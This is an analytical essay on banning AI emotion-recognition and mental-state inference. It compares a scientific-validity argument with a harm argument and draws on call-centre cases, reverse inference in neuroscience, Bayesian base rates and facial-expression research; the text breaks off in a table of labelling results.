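# Scientific Validity as a Ground for Banning AI Inferences About Mental States

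## What the bans cover and the two reasons given for them

Mental-state inference is a technical process that assigns a person an emotion, intention, mood, trait or other inner state from data about them, which may come from their face, voice, typing or conversation. The European Union's AI Act has prohibited emotion recognition in the workplace since February 2025, as Fisher (2026) notes in *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?*, and the same ban covers education. California's governor approved a comparable rule on 30 September 2026. From January 2027, under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), employers may not use AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict an employee's emotional state. Supporters of such bans argue that the inferences are scientifically unsound or that they would do harm even if they were right, and many argue both.

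### A call centre that flags anger

Suppose a call centre uses software that flags workers as "angry". The software receives the audio of every call and measures the loudness, pitch and pace of the worker's speech. It computes a score from these measurements, and when the score passes a threshold, it attaches the label "angry" to the call and to the worker's name. A supervisor uses the labels to decide which calls to replay and whether to speak to the worker. The number of labels each month also affects the worker's performance rating, which helps determine their pay. The worker can see the rating but not the measurements used to produce it.

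The case is a composite, but Budapest Bank ran something close to it. According to *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence*, a case summary the European Data Protection Board published in 2022, software searched the bank's new customer-service recordings for keywords every night and estimated each caller's emotional state. It ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and designated employees used the ranking to decide whom to ring back. *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI*, by the law firm CMS, reports that the bank also used the results to rate the work of its call-handling staff. Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, roughly €650,000. Its objections concerned secrecy more than accuracy, since the bank had told callers nothing about the analysis and had given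 them no way to object. The authority did not hold that analysing calls with AI is unlawful in itself.

Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report that 81.3 per cent of surveyed respondents in British telecoms and finance call centres face constant voice recording, typically with sentiment analysis, which scores what people say as positive or negative. Workers describe unexplained drops in their scores and fear penalties for their tone or accent. Union representatives say the scores can move variable pay by up to 40 per cent, though this is their upper figure and not a measured average. Other employers use the output to prompt workers directly. At the insurer MetLife, according to Tech Brew, software tracks the energy, pace and tone of call-centre workers' voices and displays a coffee cup on the screen of a worker who sounds tired.

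### Inferring, recording and identifying

Software can analyse a recording of a worker's call to tell who is speaking, that her voice grew louder in the fourth minute and, supposedly, that she was angry. Telling who is speaking is identification, which can be checked against the staff rota. The rise in loudness is behaviour, which can be confirmed with a sound meter. Only the claim about anger is a mental-state inference. No instrument can check it in the same way, and the closest alternatives are the worker's own report and the opinions of people who heard the call.

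The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* make the same distinction between behaviour and emotion. Concluding that a person is happy is emotion recognition, but observing that the person is smiling is not, so a broadcaster may count how often its presenters smile at the camera. A raised voice is also only behaviour until someone uses it to identify or infer an emotion.

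This boundary is fairly easy to evade. A vendor that changes a label from "angry" to "raised voice" has arguably stopped inferring a mental state, but a supervisor who reads the new label may still conclude that the worker is angry and dock their pay. The Commission blocks one form of this evasion by treating an "angry attitude" as an emotion, but it cannot block every form without also forbidding employers to notice that someone is shouting.

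The word "angry" is also ambiguous. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, distinguishes the emotion a speaker feels, the emotion the speaker is trying to convey and the emotion a listener perceives. A worker dealing with an abusive caller may feel calm, intend to sound stern and strike a listener as furious. The label "angry" is a claim about the worker, and a supervisor will usually take it as one, even though the call centre could fairly say that it only wants to know how she comes across to customers. Mohammad considers the framing in terms of felt emotion common in the scientific literature and perhaps the one that people misuse most often.

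### The validity ground and the harm ground

A measure is valid if it captures the state it is supposed to capture, and does so accurately enough for the way people use it. A label that is right six times in ten might be good enough for choosing which calls a supervisor replays first, but far too unreliable to justify cutting somebody's pay.

The validity ground is the argument that the law should ban an inference because it does not work. Applied to the call centre, the argument is that the sound of a worker's voice is not good enough evidence for labelling her angry. She may have spoken loudly because the line was bad, or because she always speaks that way. The employer still acts on the label, so workers lose money over feelings they did not have. Invalidity alone would not justify a ban, since many things that do not work, such as horoscopes, remain on sale. The case for a ban also depends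 on someone with power over the worker relying on the result, and on her being harmed when it is wrong.

Some supporters of the validity ground claim only that current systems do not work well enough, or that nobody has shown that they do, while others claim that such systems could never work. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, uses the term "Impossible AI" for systems built for tasks where "no specific AI developed for the task can ever possibly work", a phrase Sharma borrows from earlier work by Raji and colleagues. Sharma lists emotion prediction among the common examples, but does not try to prove that it belongs there or commit to a complete ban.

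The harm ground is the argument that the law should ban an inference because it harms people, even when it is correct. Suppose the system correctly labels the worker as angry, although she hid her anger, followed the script and solved the customer's problem. Her employer now knows something she had kept private and can hold it against her. On the harm ground, this correct inference is objectionable, and a more accurate system would produce more like it.

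A ban that rests on the modest validity ground loses its justification if a vendor returns in three years with good test results, and the vendor can then fairly ask why the ban remains. The ambitious version avoids this problem, but it is much harder to prove, and a seller can often get round it by claiming less. Mohammad, for example, says that machines can never infer a person's true emotional state, but that they can infer some small aspect of people's emotions, or of what people are trying to convey, well enough to be useful in some contexts. A call centre that says "this worker sounded angry to most listeners" has made a claim that it can test against listeners' judgements, and the argument that true feelings are hidden does not apply to that claim.

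The harm ground does not depend on how well the technology works, so its defenders have to explain why accurate knowledge of someone's mental state is wrongful. Supervisors listened in on calls and judged people's tempers long before software did, and few people think a supervisor who correctly notices an employee's anger has done wrong. Software may be different because it can cover every call, while a supervisor samples a few, or because the record persists. Defenders also have to say where the ban should stop. A doctor who uses software to detect depression wants accurate knowledge of a mental state too. Under the Commission's reading of the AI Act, a call centre may not track its workers' anger but may track its customers' anger, for instance to help staff cope with difficult callers. Defenders have to explain why knowing about the workers' anger is worse than knowing about the customers'.

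A critic can hold both grounds, which seems safest because the case for a ban then survives the loss of either. The two are mostly compatible because they apply to different labels. Any real system will be wrong about some workers and right about others, and a critic may object both when it mislabels a calm worker and when it exposes an angry one. The grounds would conflict if every label were noise, since noise reveals nothing about anyone and it is hard to see how it could invade the privacy of the mind. The system also requires constant recording of all workers, whether or not its labels are correct. Each ground still needs its own evidence, because studies showing that the labels are often wrong do not show that correct labels do harm.

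### The demand for bans

The call for a ban took shape in the United States in 2019, the year the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues published a large review of research on facial expressions and emotion. The first recommendation in the AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019) was that regulators should ban "affect recognition" in important decisions about people's lives, and that companies should stop deploying it in the meantime. These decisions included whom to hire, what to charge for insurance, how much pain a patient is in and how a student is doing. The institute, a research centre then at New York University, used the term for technology that is claimed to detect personality, emotions, mental health and other interior states. Its stated reason was the technology's "contested scientific foundations". An item on the institute's website, *Researchers Criticize AI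 Software That Predicts Emotions*, adds that there was still time to stop widespread adoption.

"Contested" is a much weaker claim than "impossible", and the institute's recommendation was correspondingly limited. Sharma points out that it did not ask for an end to research or development. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, took a similar position in 2021. It recommended banning affective computing (the wider field that includes emotion recognition) in federal law enforcement, citing unreliability and a thin scientific basis. It declined to recommend an outright ban because some uses might prove valuable and deserved more research. Applied consistently, the modest validity ground supports roughly this degree of restriction.

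In June 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire the features of Azure Face, its commercial face-analysis service, that purported to infer emotional states. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft said its work with internal and external researchers had raised questions about privacy, the lack of agreement on what "emotions" are, and the inability to generalise the link between facial expression and emotional state across use cases, regions and demographic groups. It also said that open access to features that predict sensitive attributes made misuse easier, including stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. The concerns about definition and generalisation belong to the validity ground, and privacy belongs to the harm ground. Misuse could fall under either, since an employer can discriminate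 using a correct label or a false one.

Two details of Microsoft's withdrawal are hard to explain by scientific doubt alone. Microsoft retired smile detection along with emotion detection, although a camera can record a smile without any claim about happiness. It also kept the retired capabilities for controlled accessibility uses, naming Seeing AI, its app for blind and partially sighted people. If the link between face and feeling does not generalise, that problem affects blind users too. The exception makes more sense if Microsoft based its decision on how the capabilities would be used. A blind person who learns that a friend is smiling gets roughly the same information as a sighted person, and it doesn't affect anyone's wages. The withdrawal was also narrower than some coverage suggested. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* notes that the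 retirement applied only to Azure Face, and that the company's promise to "carefully analyse" other systems that infer emotions was a much weaker commitment.

The first draft of the European Union's AI Act, in 2021, allowed emotion recognition with little more than notice to the people analysed and some additional data protection. According to Sharma, a large coalition of civil society groups responded that the technology was pseudoscientific and could not do what was claimed for it. In 2023 Marda and Jakubowska, writing for the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 and the digital-rights network EDRi, argued for a complete ban. They take the ambitious version of the validity ground, holding that these technologies "by definition, will never do what they claim to do" and that waiting for better accuracy is therefore pointless. Part of their evidence is an American programme, begun in 2007,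 that trained airport security officers to spot deception and fear in travellers' faces and behaviour. Some of the officers thought it lacked scientific validity, and government auditors called for cuts to its funding.

Marda and Jakubowska then set validity aside and argue that emotion recognition would still violate human dignity. Two of the harms they list, constant surveillance and the loss of privacy, would remain if the systems became accurate. But discrimination against neurodiverse people, whose expressions may not fit a developer's idea of an emotion, depends largely on the systems misreading them, as does much of the complaint that individuals cannot disprove a system's conclusions about them. Their argument from harm is therefore somewhat narrower than it first appears, but still substantial.

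In June 2023, US Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon welcomed the EU's proposed restrictions in a statement that his office published as *EU Restrictions on AI Emotion Detection Products*. He said that companies were building emotion detection on "bunk science" and called the technology "little more than digital palm reading". The dangers he named, flawed hiring decisions and police alerts based on false assumptions, both come from error. He did not object in the statement to systems that read people correctly. The law the EU later adopted limits the ban to work and education, a narrowing that Sharma attributes to political compromise. It leaves out border control, one of Marda and Jakubowska's main concerns.

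## Reasoning backwards from a signal to a mental state

Anger may well make people speak louder, but the call centre's software infers from a loud voice that the worker is angry. Whether the software works depends on this inference. Neuroscientists call it reverse inference, which means reasoning from an observed signal back to the mental state that supposedly produced it. They have argued about it since the mid-2000s, because researchers can make the same kind of inference from brain scans.

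### From fear to brain activity and back

In a typical brain-imaging experiment, researchers give people a task that should engage a particular mental process and record which brain regions become more active. If frightening tasks usually activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, the researchers can predict that the next frightened person's amygdala will be active. Calzavarini and Cevolani call this forward inference in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. An active amygdala does not necessarily mean that a person is afraid, because other things may activate it as well.

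In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack complained of an "epidemic" of this backward step and admitted that his own papers contained it. In one of his examples, researchers scanned mother rats and found more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when the rats suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

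Inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is a fallacy in deductive logic. Rain makes the grass wet, but wet grass does not prove that it rained, since a sprinkler could have wet it. The inference would be valid only if the region were active when the process was engaged and at no other time. Poldrack did not consider the inference worthless, because wet grass is still some evidence of rain, and scientists often reason from effects to likely causes when they look for new hypotheses. Its value depends on how much evidence the signal provides. Poldrack also pointed out that inferences from behaviour, such as a raised voice, have the same limits as inferences from brain scans.

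### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the chance that a person is in a certain state once someone has observed a signal:

P(state | signal) = [P(signal | state) × P(state)] ÷ [P(signal | state) × P(state) + P(signal | no state) × P(no state)]

The vertical bar means "given". P(signal | state) is how often the signal appears when the state is present, which emotion researchers call reliability. P(signal | no state) is how often the signal appears when the state is absent. When this is low, the signal has high specificity, meaning that it appears with one state and not with others. P(state), the base rate or prior, is how common the state is in the group before anyone looks at the signal. P(no state) is the share of the group without the state. The top of the fraction covers the cases where signal and state occur together, and the bottom covers every case where the signal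 occurs.

Poldrack illustrates the rule with the weather. Suppose it rains on 20 per cent of days, the sky is cloudy on 30 per cent, and every rainy day is cloudy. Clouds are then a perfectly reliable sign of rain in the sense above, but it rains on only two thirds of cloudy days.

He then applied the rule to Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that neuroscientists associate with language. He searched BrainMap, a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 published papers, for activity inside a 20-millimetre cube in that area. The cube was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19 per cent) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8.5 per cent). If a researcher initially gives a task a 0.5 probability of engaging language, activity in the cube raises that probability to 0.69. The odds rise from 1:1 to 2.3:1, so the Bayes factor, the number by which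 the evidence multiplies the odds, is 2.3. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and a factor above 10 is strong evidence.

The starting figure of 0.5 was an illustration, and a fairly generous one, since language comparisons made up 27 per cent of the database. At that base rate, the same activity gives a probability of about 45 per cent, so a researcher who inferred language from it would be wrong slightly more often than right. Better measurement helps somewhat. The Bayes factor rose to 4.5 when Poldrack shrank the cube to 4 millimetres and fell to 1.7 when he enlarged it to 40 millimetres.

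### What the call centre's flags are worth

The same calculation shows how much a supervisor should believe a flag. Suppose that workers are angry on 5 per cent of calls, and that the software flags 70 per cent of those calls and 20 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 calls, workers are angry on 500, and the software flags 350 of those. It also flags 1,900 of the other 9,500 calls. Only 350 of the 2,250 flags, or about 16 per cent, are right. The table compares this case with two others, all with invented figures.

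| Calls on which the worker is angry | Angry calls flagged | Other calls flagged | Correct flags per 10,000 calls | False flags per 10,000 calls | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 20% | 350 | 1,900 | 16% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 40% | 70% | 20% | 2,800 | 1,200 | 70% |

Even with a much better detector, which catches 95 per cent of angry calls and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the rest, half of the flags are still wrong. Calm calls are so common that a small error rate among them produces as many flags as the angry calls do. In the last row, the employer uses the poorer detector on a line where workers are angry on 40 per cent of calls. Seven in ten flags are now right because anger is more common on this line.

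Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The first detector labels 79.5 per cent of calls correctly, but software that never flagged anyone would be correct for 95 per cent.

Validity therefore depends on the population as well as on the signal and the use, and it comes in degrees. A supervisor who replays the calls that the first detector flags will find anger about three times as often as one who picks calls at random. But if the employer docks pay for every flag, more than five in six deductions fall on workers who were not angry. In neuroscience, Calzavarini and Cevolani similarly accept "weak" reverse inference, which picks out hypotheses worth testing, as a legitimate strategy of discovery, but distinguish it from "strong" reverse inference, which treats the best available hypothesis as established.

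The relevant population can be as small as one person. A false-flag rate of 20 per cent is an average over the workforce, and the software may flag half the calm calls of a worker who always speaks loudly. If she is angry as often as her colleagues, and the software detects her anger as often as theirs, only about 7 per cent of her flags are correct. Researchers use the term generalisability for whether a link between signal and state holds across people, cultures and situations.

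An employer cannot learn the base rate just by counting flags. In the first case the software flags 22.5 per cent of calls, four and a half times the true rate of anger. The employer could work back to the true figure from the two error rates, since (22.5 − 20) ÷ (70 − 20) is 5 per cent. But to measure those error rates, someone has to establish on which calls the workers really were angry.

### Defences of reverse inference

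Florian Hutzler defended a narrower form of reverse inference, in which researchers calculate the probability for a given task rather than for mental life in general. A region that responds to dozens of processes across all experiments may respond to only one or two of them during a particular reading task, which makes activity there quite informative. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis but objected that researchers rarely work this way, and nearly always use reverse inference in tasks where they do not know what to expect. He also regretted that reviewers had begun using the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", since he had never called the practice wholly fallacious.

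Hutzler's defence arguably suits a call centre better than it suits most brain imaging, because the workers do much the same task every day and a vendor could in principle measure both error rates on the employer's own calls. Pointing out the logical fallacy is therefore not enough to show that emotion recognition could never work. But the defence doesn't help a vendor that measures its error rates on one group of speakers and sells the product to employers everywhere.

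The philosopher Edouard Machery, as Calzavarini and Cevolani report, dispensed with the prior. He asks only how probable the signal would be under each of two competing hypotheses. The call centre's first detector flags angry calls 3.5 times as often as other calls, so a flag favours anger over its absence by 3.5 to 1. This is a legitimate measure of evidence, and it doesn't require the base rate, which nobody knows. But the supervisor cannot determine from this ratio alone whether the worker was angry. If the odds of anger were 1 to 19 before the flag, they are still less than 1 to 5 after it.

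The ratio also depends on which alternative explanation anger is compared with. A flag may favour anger over calm without distinguishing anger from haste, or from a bad phone line that makes the worker raise her voice.

### Pain and the anterior cingulate

A dispute that began in 2015 over the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex shows how much the choice of prior can change a conclusion. This region near the midline of the brain becomes active in studies of pain, self-control, mental conflict and much else. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) used Neurosynth, an automated database that links words in published brain-imaging studies to the brain locations reported in them. They examined eight points in the region across 10,903 studies. They found significant evidence for pain at seven points, for conflict at one, and for executive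 control or salience (the brain's response to whatever stands out) at none. They concluded that pain was the only one of these processes that researchers could reliably infer from activity in the region.

Tal Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, disagreed strongly. The website's calculations assume that half of all studies concern the user's chosen term, so that users can compare common terms with rare ones. Only about 3.5 per cent of the studies in the database mentioned pain. In *Still not selective*, Yarkoni (2015) ran the calculation both ways. With a prior of 50 per cent, activity in the brain areas most closely linked to pain gave a 70 to 90 per cent probability that a study concerned pain. When he used the real frequency, the probability was at most about 20 per cent anywhere in the brain and no more than 10 per cent in most of the anterior cingulate. Someone who saw activity there would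 be more likely to be right if they guessed that the study concerned movement rather than pain, because studies of movement are much more common.

Lieberman and Eisenberger knew about the artificial prior, and had warned that a figure of 0.82 did not mean an 82 per cent chance. They relied on Z-scores, which indicate how confident one can be that an association exists at all. In their reply, which Yarkoni reproduces, they said that they had never meant to compare effect sizes, and that "selective" could mean only that pain was a more reliable source of activity than the rival terms they tested. On that reading, the dispute is partly about what "selective" means. But a well-established association can be a weak guide to any single case, and Yarkoni is right that nobody can infer pain from activity without some estimate of how likely pain was beforehand.

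For their reply, *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues (including Poldrack and Yarkoni) read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that had reported activity close to one of the disputed points. Of these studies, 12 per cent were about pain and half were about cognition.

Even this figure describes the research literature, not people's lives. Scientists choose what to study, and Yarkoni concedes that pain might be ten times as common in the real world as in his database. He thinks neither 3.5 nor 50 per cent is likely to be the true base rate. The call centre has one advantage, because it has a definite population of calls and anger occurs in some fraction of them, even if nobody has measured it.

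Pattern decoders address part of Poldrack's complaint. A decoder learns from many labelled scans how activity varies across many small points in the brain, rather than relying on whether one region is active. Researchers then test it on scans it has not seen. A pattern can be far more specific to a mental state than any region in it. Wager and colleagues, for example, cite work that found separate patterns for physical pain and social rejection within the anterior cingulate. Testing on new scans also gives researchers measured error rates instead of an informal reading of earlier papers.

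Base rates matter as much for decoders as for single regions. If a decoder is right 95 per cent of the time in a test where half the scans come from people in pain, a much smaller share of its pain results will be correct where pain is rare, as in the second row of the table. The mental states included in training matter too. Lieberman and Eisenberger observe that a decoder trained to separate pain from no pain cannot show whether the same activity might reflect working memory, because the experiment never included it. Similarly, a voice detector trained only on angry and calm recordings must label a worker who is hurried, amused or hard of hearing as either angry or calm.

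### The ground-truth problem

The error rates in these examples depend on knowing which workers were angry. In practice, the tester has to choose a ground truth, the standard that counts as the correct answer when measuring accuracy. A laboratory can check a quick test for anaemia against a full blood count, but there is no comparable test for anger. Horiuchi (2026) argues in *Governing Mental-State Inference* that the output of such a system is an attribution somebody makes about a person, and that a law calling it "mental data" would risk treating a fallible guess as a fact about the mind.

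One possible standard is self-report, in which the tester asks the worker after each call whether she was angry. Her answer records how she judges her state when asked, in the terms the questionnaire offers. Only she experienced the feeling, so her answer deserves considerable weight. But she may have forgotten her anger or not noticed it, and Mohammad observes that people cannot fully determine even their own emotional state. If her manager will see the answer, she also has a reason to say that she was calm.

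Most developers would find it easier to pay outsiders to label recordings and to treat the majority label as correct. This measures how a person comes across, and annotators who agree with one another may share the same mistaken impression. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) tested how well outsiders' labels match the writer's own. People labelled their posts with any of 27 emotions or "neutral", and human annotators and large language models then labelled the same posts. Agreement with the writers' labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The language models did better than the human annotators on most emotions, though still not well.

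Experimenters can also induce a state, for instance by insulting one group of participants and not another, and label each recording by group. They then know for certain only what they did to the participants. Some participants will find the insult funny, but their recordings will still be labelled "angry". Poldrack draws this as a chain in which the experimenter controls the task and can observe the brain or the behaviour, but cannot observe the mental process between them. Neurosynth's labels are a further step removed from the mental process, since they are words that authors used in their papers.

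A system can score very well against any of these standards without tracking what people feel. Suppose listeners label 100 of 1,000 calls as angry, mostly because the worker was loud, while the workers themselves report anger on 50 calls, and only 20 calls are in both sets. Software that has learned to measure loudness could match the listeners on every call, and the vendor could advertise 100 per cent accuracy. Yet workers would have reported anger on only a fifth of the calls it flagged, and it would miss 30 of the 50 calls on which they reported anger. Its labels would still match the workers' reports on 89 per cent of calls, because most calls would be marked as not angry in both. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, would be about 0.21.

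When experimenters induce a mental state, a decoder can also seem to detect that state while relying on something else. For example, if the experimenter always records the insulted group late in the day, the decoder can tell the groups apart by tiredness.

Researchers can still assess validity by checking whether several imperfect standards agree, especially standards that fail for different reasons. Poldrack gives the example of a study in which researchers scanned people's brains as they considered moral dilemmas, such as whether to push one person off a bridge to save several others. The researchers inferred from the active regions that these "personal" dilemmas engaged emotion. They also found that people took longer to approve of such acts than to reject them, and the reverse for impersonal dilemmas, as one might expect if approval meant overcoming an emotional reaction. The timings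 could mislead too, but the two results together are better evidence than the scans alone. An employer could likewise compare flags with confidential self-reports and with listeners' labels, and would learn something from each. The modest validity ground requires roughly this kind of evidence, which a vendor could supply.

### Does measurement have a limit that no system can pass?

The ambitious version of the validity ground needs a stronger argument, one that shows why no future system could succeed. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) offers one based on the statistics of disagreement between annotators. Its conclusion is a norm of "affective sovereignty". Inoshita builds on R. S. Kim's preprint *Implementing Affective Sovereignty*, which defines this as people's right to remain the ultimate interpreters of their own emotions. Kim defends the right on ethical grounds,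 while Inoshita wants to derive it from the limits of measurement.

The argument starts from what Inoshita calls a meaning distribution, which is the share of a whole population of annotators who would choose each label for a recording, given a fixed list of labels and fixed instructions. The recording's ambiguity can be expressed as the chance that two annotators picked at random would choose different labels, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares. If everyone would choose "angry", the ambiguity is zero.

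Real projects use only a few annotators. In Inoshita's example, two of five say "confused", two say "disappointed" and one says "neutral", which gives an ambiguity of 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04), or 0.64. Small samples understate the population's ambiguity on average, and with more than twenty possible labels, five votes provide very little information about the full distribution. Inoshita calls this uncertainty reducible because more annotators would reduce it. Disagreement within the population itself is irreducible, because it remains however many people vote and however confidently software answers "confused".

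Inoshita then adds the premise that nobody should treat a system's output as authoritative about a quantity the system cannot recover, even in principle. For instance, a kitchen scale marked in grams cannot detect a difference of half a gram. Someone must still have final authority over what the emotion meant, and Inoshita gives it to the person who felt the emotion, because that person knows the context best and because wrong labels from outside can distort how people understand themselves.

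The argument is weakest where it moves from "irreducible" to "unrecoverable". No amount of study will make a single toss of a fair coin predictable, but a thousand tosses are enough to measure the chance of heads quite precisely. A split among annotators can be measured in the same way. In Inoshita's own equations, the sample converges on the true distribution as annotators are added, and a system could report "40 per cent confused, 40 per cent disappointed" instead of a single answer. The tendency of small samples to understate ambiguity can also be corrected. For the measure used here, multiplying the result by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of annotators, removes the bias on average and turns 0.64 into 0.80. An estimate from five votes would still be very uncertain, but more votes would make it less so. The kitchen scale analogy has the same problem, since anyone who needs to weigh half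 a gram can buy a finer scale.

A further difficulty is that the meaning distribution consists of other people's votes. If every annotator hears anger in the voice of a worker who was calm, the ambiguity is zero, and the statistical argument gives no reason to reject the label even though it is wrong. The worker also has no special knowledge of how strangers would vote. Her claim to the final say rests on her knowledge of the context and on the harm of false labels, and neither reason depends on the statistics.

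Inoshita's warning about confidence is still sound. At best, the supervisor can use a well-calibrated score of 95 per cent to estimate how often annotators would give that label, not how often the worker felt that way. Inoshita expects that many recordings with high confidence scores will also be highly ambiguous, but leaves measuring this to future work. The distinction between groups and individuals is also useful, because an employer that knew the first detector's error rates could correctly estimate that workers were angry on 5 per cent of calls, even though five in six of the detector's individual flags were wrong.

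Affective sovereignty would not require a ban. Inoshita asks that people be able to see, correct or reject the label, but does not object to emotion reading itself. This authority is procedural, so people have it even when they are wrong about their own emotions. For example, a worker who had been furious could remove a correct "angry" label from her record.

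## What facial, vocal and bodily signals reveal about emotion

A scowl or a raised voice is useful evidence of anger only if it occurs much more often with anger than without it. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how such signals relate to emotions, and have concentrated on the face, largely because of one influential theory.

### The common view

Paul Ekman, an American psychologist, argued from cross-cultural research that people everywhere recognise the same facial expressions for six emotions he called basic: happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise. On this theory, happy people smile, angry people scowl and frightened people gasp with wide eyes. Ekman helped create the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which trained coders use to record visible facial movements as numbered "action units". One proposed expression of anger combines the units for lowered brows, raised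 upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips. FACS describes only the movements, so the claim that they express anger needs separate evidence.

The practice of matching particular facial expressions to particular emotions goes back to Charles Darwin, who in 1872 relied on photographs by the neurologist Duchenne and drawings by the anatomist Charles Bell. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) points out that Darwin stipulated which face belonged to which emotion rather than discovering it by observation.

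Basic emotion theorists expect expressions to vary around a prototype, such as a scowl for anger, and they explain larger departures by influences outside the emotion, such as customs about which feelings people may show. They hold that each prototype occurs often enough with its emotion, and rarely enough without it, for an observer to infer the emotion from the expression. Barrett and colleagues criticize a simplified version of this theory, which they call the "common view". Microsoft expressed this view when it told customers of an emotion-reading service, which it later withdrew, that emotions such as anger and contempt were "cross-culturally and universally communicated with particular facial expressions". Many scientists held a similar view. In a 2014 survey of emotion researchers, 119 of the 149 who replied said there was compelling evidence for universal signals of some emotions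 in the face or voice.

### The criteria and the thresholds

The review's five authors came from different theoretical traditions. They examined studies of adults in industrialised countries and in small, remote societies, and of infants, children and people born blind. They judged the evidence by four criteria: reliability, specificity, generalisability and validity. Hardly any study had tested validity by checking whether people who scowled were angry, so the review mostly concerns the other three criteria.

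The thresholds for reliability come from basic emotion researchers. If people make the predicted face in at least 70 per cent of cases, the evidence is strong. Between 40 and 69 per cent it is moderate, between 20 and 39 per cent weak, and below 20 per cent it does not support the theory. These thresholds are conventions, and a use with low stakes might tolerate a weaker signal, but they have the advantage of having been chosen by the theory's own supporters.

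Research on facial expressions includes two kinds of study that people often confuse. In a production study, researchers provoke an emotion, for instance with a film clip, and record participants' facial movements. In a perception study, researchers show participants a face, usually in a posed photograph, and ask what the person feels. An employer who wants to know whether workers are angry needs the results of production studies, because perception studies measure only what observers believe about faces.

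### How often people make the predicted face

The review's largest set of results on whether people make the predicted face when they feel an emotion came from a meta-analysis, which statistically combined 47 studies with 3,599 participants in total. On average, people made the predicted face in 19 per cent of emotional episodes, with figures for individual emotions ranging from 15 to 25 per cent. Studies that measured intensity instead found an average correlation of 0.32 between the strength of the expression and the strength of the emotion, with a range from 0.25 to 0.38. By the review's thresholds, these results are weak evidence at best.

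Durán and Fernández-Dols followed that meta-analysis with another, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021). They first applied the strictest test, including only studies that had used FACS to measure the full expression, and found an average effect size of 0.13, where 1 would mean that emotion and expression always went together. Under less strict criteria, in a wider set of 76 studies and 4,487 participants, the average correlation was 0.31 and the predicted face appeared in 22 per cent of episodes.

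Witkower, Rule and Tracy drew the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023). They calculated that the association was one and a half times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76 per cent of the effects reported in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also objected to some of Durán and Fernández-Dols's exclusions, such as leaving out studies that compared the same person across different emotions and not counting "amusement" as happiness in the main analysis. They suggest that including these studies would have made the effects larger still.

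Much of this dispute is about what "reliably" means. A correlation of 0.31 is far from chance, which matters to a psychologist who wants to know whether anger affects the face at all. But it leaves about 90 per cent of the variation unexplained, so it is a poor guide for a supervisor who wants to know whether a particular worker is angry. The reply is good evidence against the claim that faces and feelings are unrelated, but it does not show that the products can reliably identify what a person feels.

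Most production studies did not report how often people made the predicted face without the emotion, so specificity remains largely unknown. The results are poor where researchers have measured it. In two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners produced a "Duchenne" smile, which raises the cheeks as well as the lips and supposedly shows authentic happiness. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

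Studies of infants found even less of a match. In one, researchers held one-year-olds' arms still to make them angry. Only 24 per cent made the predicted anger face, while 54 per cent made the movements proposed for surprise. When a masked stranger approached, 13 per cent showed the fear expression and 37 per cent the one for joy. The researchers had to assume that restraint angered the babies and the stranger frightened them, so some of the mismatch may come from wrong guesses about what the babies felt. People born blind cannot have copied expressions by sight. In the better-designed studies, published since 1980, they moved their faces much as sighted people did, and both groups produced the predicted expressions with weak reliability at best.

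Barrett and colleagues found no study that systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in a small, remote society. The claim that people everywhere produce the same expressions has therefore depended on photographs, informal observation and what people say when they look at faces.

### What observers see in a face

The strongest numerical support for the common view comes from perception studies. A 2002 meta-analysis combined 87 studies with more than 22,000 participants. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) reports that, in this meta-analysis, participants from Western countries chose the expected answer about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for participants from cultures less similar to the United States.

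In 95 per cent of those studies, however, participants had to choose from a short list. Someone who sees a scowl and may answer only "anger", "disgust", "fear", "happiness", "sadness" or "surprise" cannot say that the person is concentrating or has stomach ache. They can also reach the expected answer by ruling out the others. When people use their own words, agreement is much lower. The table shows this for people from several language groups who labelled the faces closest to the six proposed expressions. The last column comes from an older study in which members of the Fore people of Papua New Guinea posed each emotion and American students chose from six words, so guessing would have been right about 17 per cent of the time.

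| Emotion | Expected label, observers using their own words | Expected label, American students judging Fore poses |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 49% | 73% |
| Anger | 40% | 51% |
| Sadness | 37% | 68% |
| Fear | 35% | 18% |
| Surprise | 32% | 27% |
| Disgust | 25% | 46% |

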